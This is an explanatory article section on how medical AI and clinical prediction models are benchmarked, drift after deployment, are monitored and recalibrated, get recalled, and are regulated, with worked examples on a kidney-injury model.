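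### What a safety benchmark counts as safe

MedGuard is a benchmark of 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors and manipulation. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that 16 LLMs did worse on MedGuard than on ordinary tests of medical knowledge. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and scored higher on average than the four models they were compared with. Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped only a little, and inconsistently.

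The lowest scores were for racial equity, averaging 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. For the equity questions, the researchers changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and checked whether the model's prediction stayed the same. Half of these questions were about the risk of death and half about health care costs.

Some of those changes in prediction would be worrying, but a change is not always unsafe, since men and women with the same test results can have different risks of death. A model that predicts health care costs accurately may give different predictions by race, which does harm if a hospital uses them to allocate care, as with the care management algorithm. The score shows that the models respond to demographic details, but a hospital can't judge whether that is a fault without knowing how it will use the prediction.

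Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting weak systems. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes one on which the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher for safety than ten internists working without AI, while the internists beat the weakest models by 19.2 points. But *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* warns that developers can tune their models to a fixed set of questions, and proposes using other AI programs to keep altering the test cases.

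Testing a model on its own also leaves out the person using it. A study described in Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) suggests that consulting an LLM may not improve ordinary people's choices about common health problems.

### What changes after release

A system can pass a good test and become less safe later because the conditions in which it is used change. The patients may get older, or the disease may become rarer. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or its laboratory may change a measurement method. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which a change in measurement made a model's predicted risks wrong.

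Medical practice also changes, sometimes suddenly. If regulators withdraw a dangerous drug, a programmer can delete it from a system of written rules. Challen and colleagues point out that a system trained on old records may keep recommending the drug, because it has no past data on what doctors should do instead.

EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, gradually became less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports its results for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. A hospital where 5% of patients died would then have looked much safer than expected, although its death rate was nearly twice the average.

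The model itself may also change. The company behind an LLM can replace it with a new version, and a hospital may rewrite the model's instructions. Newer versions are usually better on average, but tests of the old version do not show which cases the new one gets wrong.

Some drift does little harm. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks for sepsis and delirium became less accurate over the years in some hospitals, but the models remained just as useful for decisions.

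### How monitoring would detect drift in a kidney-injury model

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained models to predict this sudden loss of kidney function from the hospital records of American veterans admitted in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. Over that time, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

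Challen and colleagues cite this as a case where false alarms increased as the disease became rarer. The table shows part of the reason, using the real rates of kidney injury and an invented sensitivity of 55% and specificity of 80%, which are plausible for a model with that AUROC.

| | At the 2003 rate | At the 2012 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Patients with a kidney injury | 7,700 | 6,200 |
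| True alarms | 4,235 | 3,410 |
| False alarms | 18,460 | 18,760 |
| False alarms for each true one | 4.4 | 5.5 |

The number of false alarms hardly rises here, but staff have to check more false alarms for each patient they help. In the real hospitals, patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. If these raised the models' risk scores, more patients would have crossed the threshold even as injuries became less common.

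Monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem. The simplest check that would catch it compares the number of injuries that occurred in a period with the number expected, which is the sum of all the patients' predicted risks.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, and the model still predicts an average injury risk of 7.7% when the true rate is 6.2%. In one month, the model would predict 77 injuries and the hospital would record 62. Monthly counts typically vary by about eight by chance, so a gap of 15 is suspicious but not conclusive. Over three months, the model would predict 231 injuries and the hospital would record 186. Three-month counts typically vary by about 15 by chance, so the safety team should investigate a gap of 45.

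A longer period gives a clearer answer but delays the warning. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of Covid-19 patients, describes the same trade-off and uses the most recent 2,000 patients. Slow drift is harder to detect. The fall in kidney injuries took nine years, so the gap after one year would have been only one or two cases per 1,000 patients.

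Once the team has ruled out a recording error, it can recalibrate the model by adjusting the predicted risks to match current patients. The odds of kidney injury at the 2012 rate are about 79% of the odds at the 2003 rate. Multiplying each patient's odds by 0.79 turns a displayed risk of 20% into about 16.5%. If the threshold were 18%, that patient would no longer trigger an alarm. False alarms would fall, but so would sensitivity, so someone should check whether the threshold is still appropriate.

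*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other updating methods it tested. But in the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating models when nothing had changed left them slightly less well calibrated than a model left alone, presumably because they had adjusted to chance variation. Davis and colleagues recommend responding to rapid drift when it happens instead of relying only on a yearly schedule.

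A hospital can also get earlier warnings by monitoring the model's input data. *Validation is not enough* examined deployed systems and found that missing and late data often increased before the predicted risks became unreliable, and were better warning signs than changes in the patients. If kidney test results start reaching the software six hours late, staff can find and fix the fault without waiting three months for a count of injuries.

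### When treatment changes the outcome

Using a model changes the link between patients' measurements and their outcomes, as *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out about a model for chest pain. As in the earlier radiotherapy example, calibration can worsen even when doctors use a model well, and recalibrating the model can then undo the benefit.

Suppose the kidney model flags 1,000 patients, each with a 20% risk of kidney injury, so that 200 would develop one under usual care. Doctors stop drugs that damage the kidneys, and only 120 patients develop one. The monitoring software reports that the model overestimates risk, just as it did when the disease became rarer. If the hospital recalibrates the model, similar patients will show a risk of 12%, below the alarm threshold of 18%. Doctors will no longer be alerted and will continue the drugs, and the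 number of injuries will return to 200.

The hospital needs to know what would have happened without the alarm. It can find out most reliably by hiding the alarm for a randomly chosen group of patients, but few hospitals would do this once they believe the alarms prevent harm. In Penda's study in Kenya, for example, a patient died after red alerts that the clinician could not see. A hospital could instead introduce the system on one ward at a time and compare wards, or record which flagged patients had their treatment changed. Recording treatment changes is the weaker method, because doctors may change treatment mainly for the patients who worry them most.

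### Recalls and the evidence before authorisation

Recalls give some idea of how often checks before sale miss faults in AI devices. Lin and colleagues studied 691 devices cleared by the FDA and found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of them, 113 times in total and mostly for software problems. Reports to the FDA linked 36 devices to 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Only six of the devices' public summaries included data from a randomised trial.

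In a similar count published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, a Johns Hopkins team found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. This does not prove that validation would have prevented those recalls, because devices also differ in age, complexity and how widely hospitals use them.

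A recall can mean a software correction while the device stays in use, so it does not always indicate serious danger. Recall counts also omit faults that nobody noticed or reported, so the low share of recalled devices, about 6% in both studies, is weak evidence that the rest are safe.

### What regulators require after release

American manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement protects patients from careless updates, but it also discourages manufacturers from correcting drift. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks.

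The maker of a kidney-injury model could use such a plan to recalibrate the model whenever far fewer injuries occurred than expected, as long as sensitivity stayed above an agreed minimum. The plans are optional, and a change outside the plan could still need a new review. Manufacturers also have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about, but reporting depends on somebody connecting the harm to the device.

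The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its lifetime. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring after sale and human oversight. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

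In June 2025, Great Britain introduced stricter rules on monitoring after sale, which also require manufacturers to actively gather data. That September, its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

These rules place most of the duty on manufacturers, while hospitals hold the records that show what happened to patients. A model that gradually raises more false alarms may never cause what a hospital would recognise as a serious incident. Manufacturers and hospitals need to agree in advance who will compare predictions with outcomes and who will pay for it.

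### How long patients should wait

Requiring more evidence before release delays any benefit. If a sound system would prevent ten serious injuries a month, delaying its release for a year-long trial leaves 120 injuries unprevented. Supporters of early release add that some faults appear only in ordinary use, so a longer test may not find them. Critics answer that early patients, usually without knowing it, bear the risk of faults that a trial would have found.

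Which side is right depends partly on how quickly a hospital would notice a fault. In an invented example, a system has an 80% chance of being sound and preventing ten injuries a month, and a 20% chance of having a fault that causes 30 a month. A year-long trial would reveal the fault but delay the benefit:

expected injuries not prevented during the trial = 0.8 × 10 × 12 = 96

Immediate release would expose patients to the fault until someone found it:

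expected injuries caused = 0.2 × 30 × months until detection = 6 × months until detection

Immediate release does less harm than delayed release if the hospital would find the fault in less than 16 months, and more harm if it would take longer.

Past cases suggest that faults may not be found quickly. The coding fault in QRISK2 lasted seven years, and the independent test of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan came three years after the model's release. Hospitals that do not compare predictions with outcomes therefore have a stronger reason to demand a trial before deployment. A few hospitals with good monitoring could reasonably start earlier, exposing fewer patients to any undiscovered fault and giving other hospitals evidence from ordinary use. Each new hospital would still need its own checks, because sepsis predictions varied considerably between sites.
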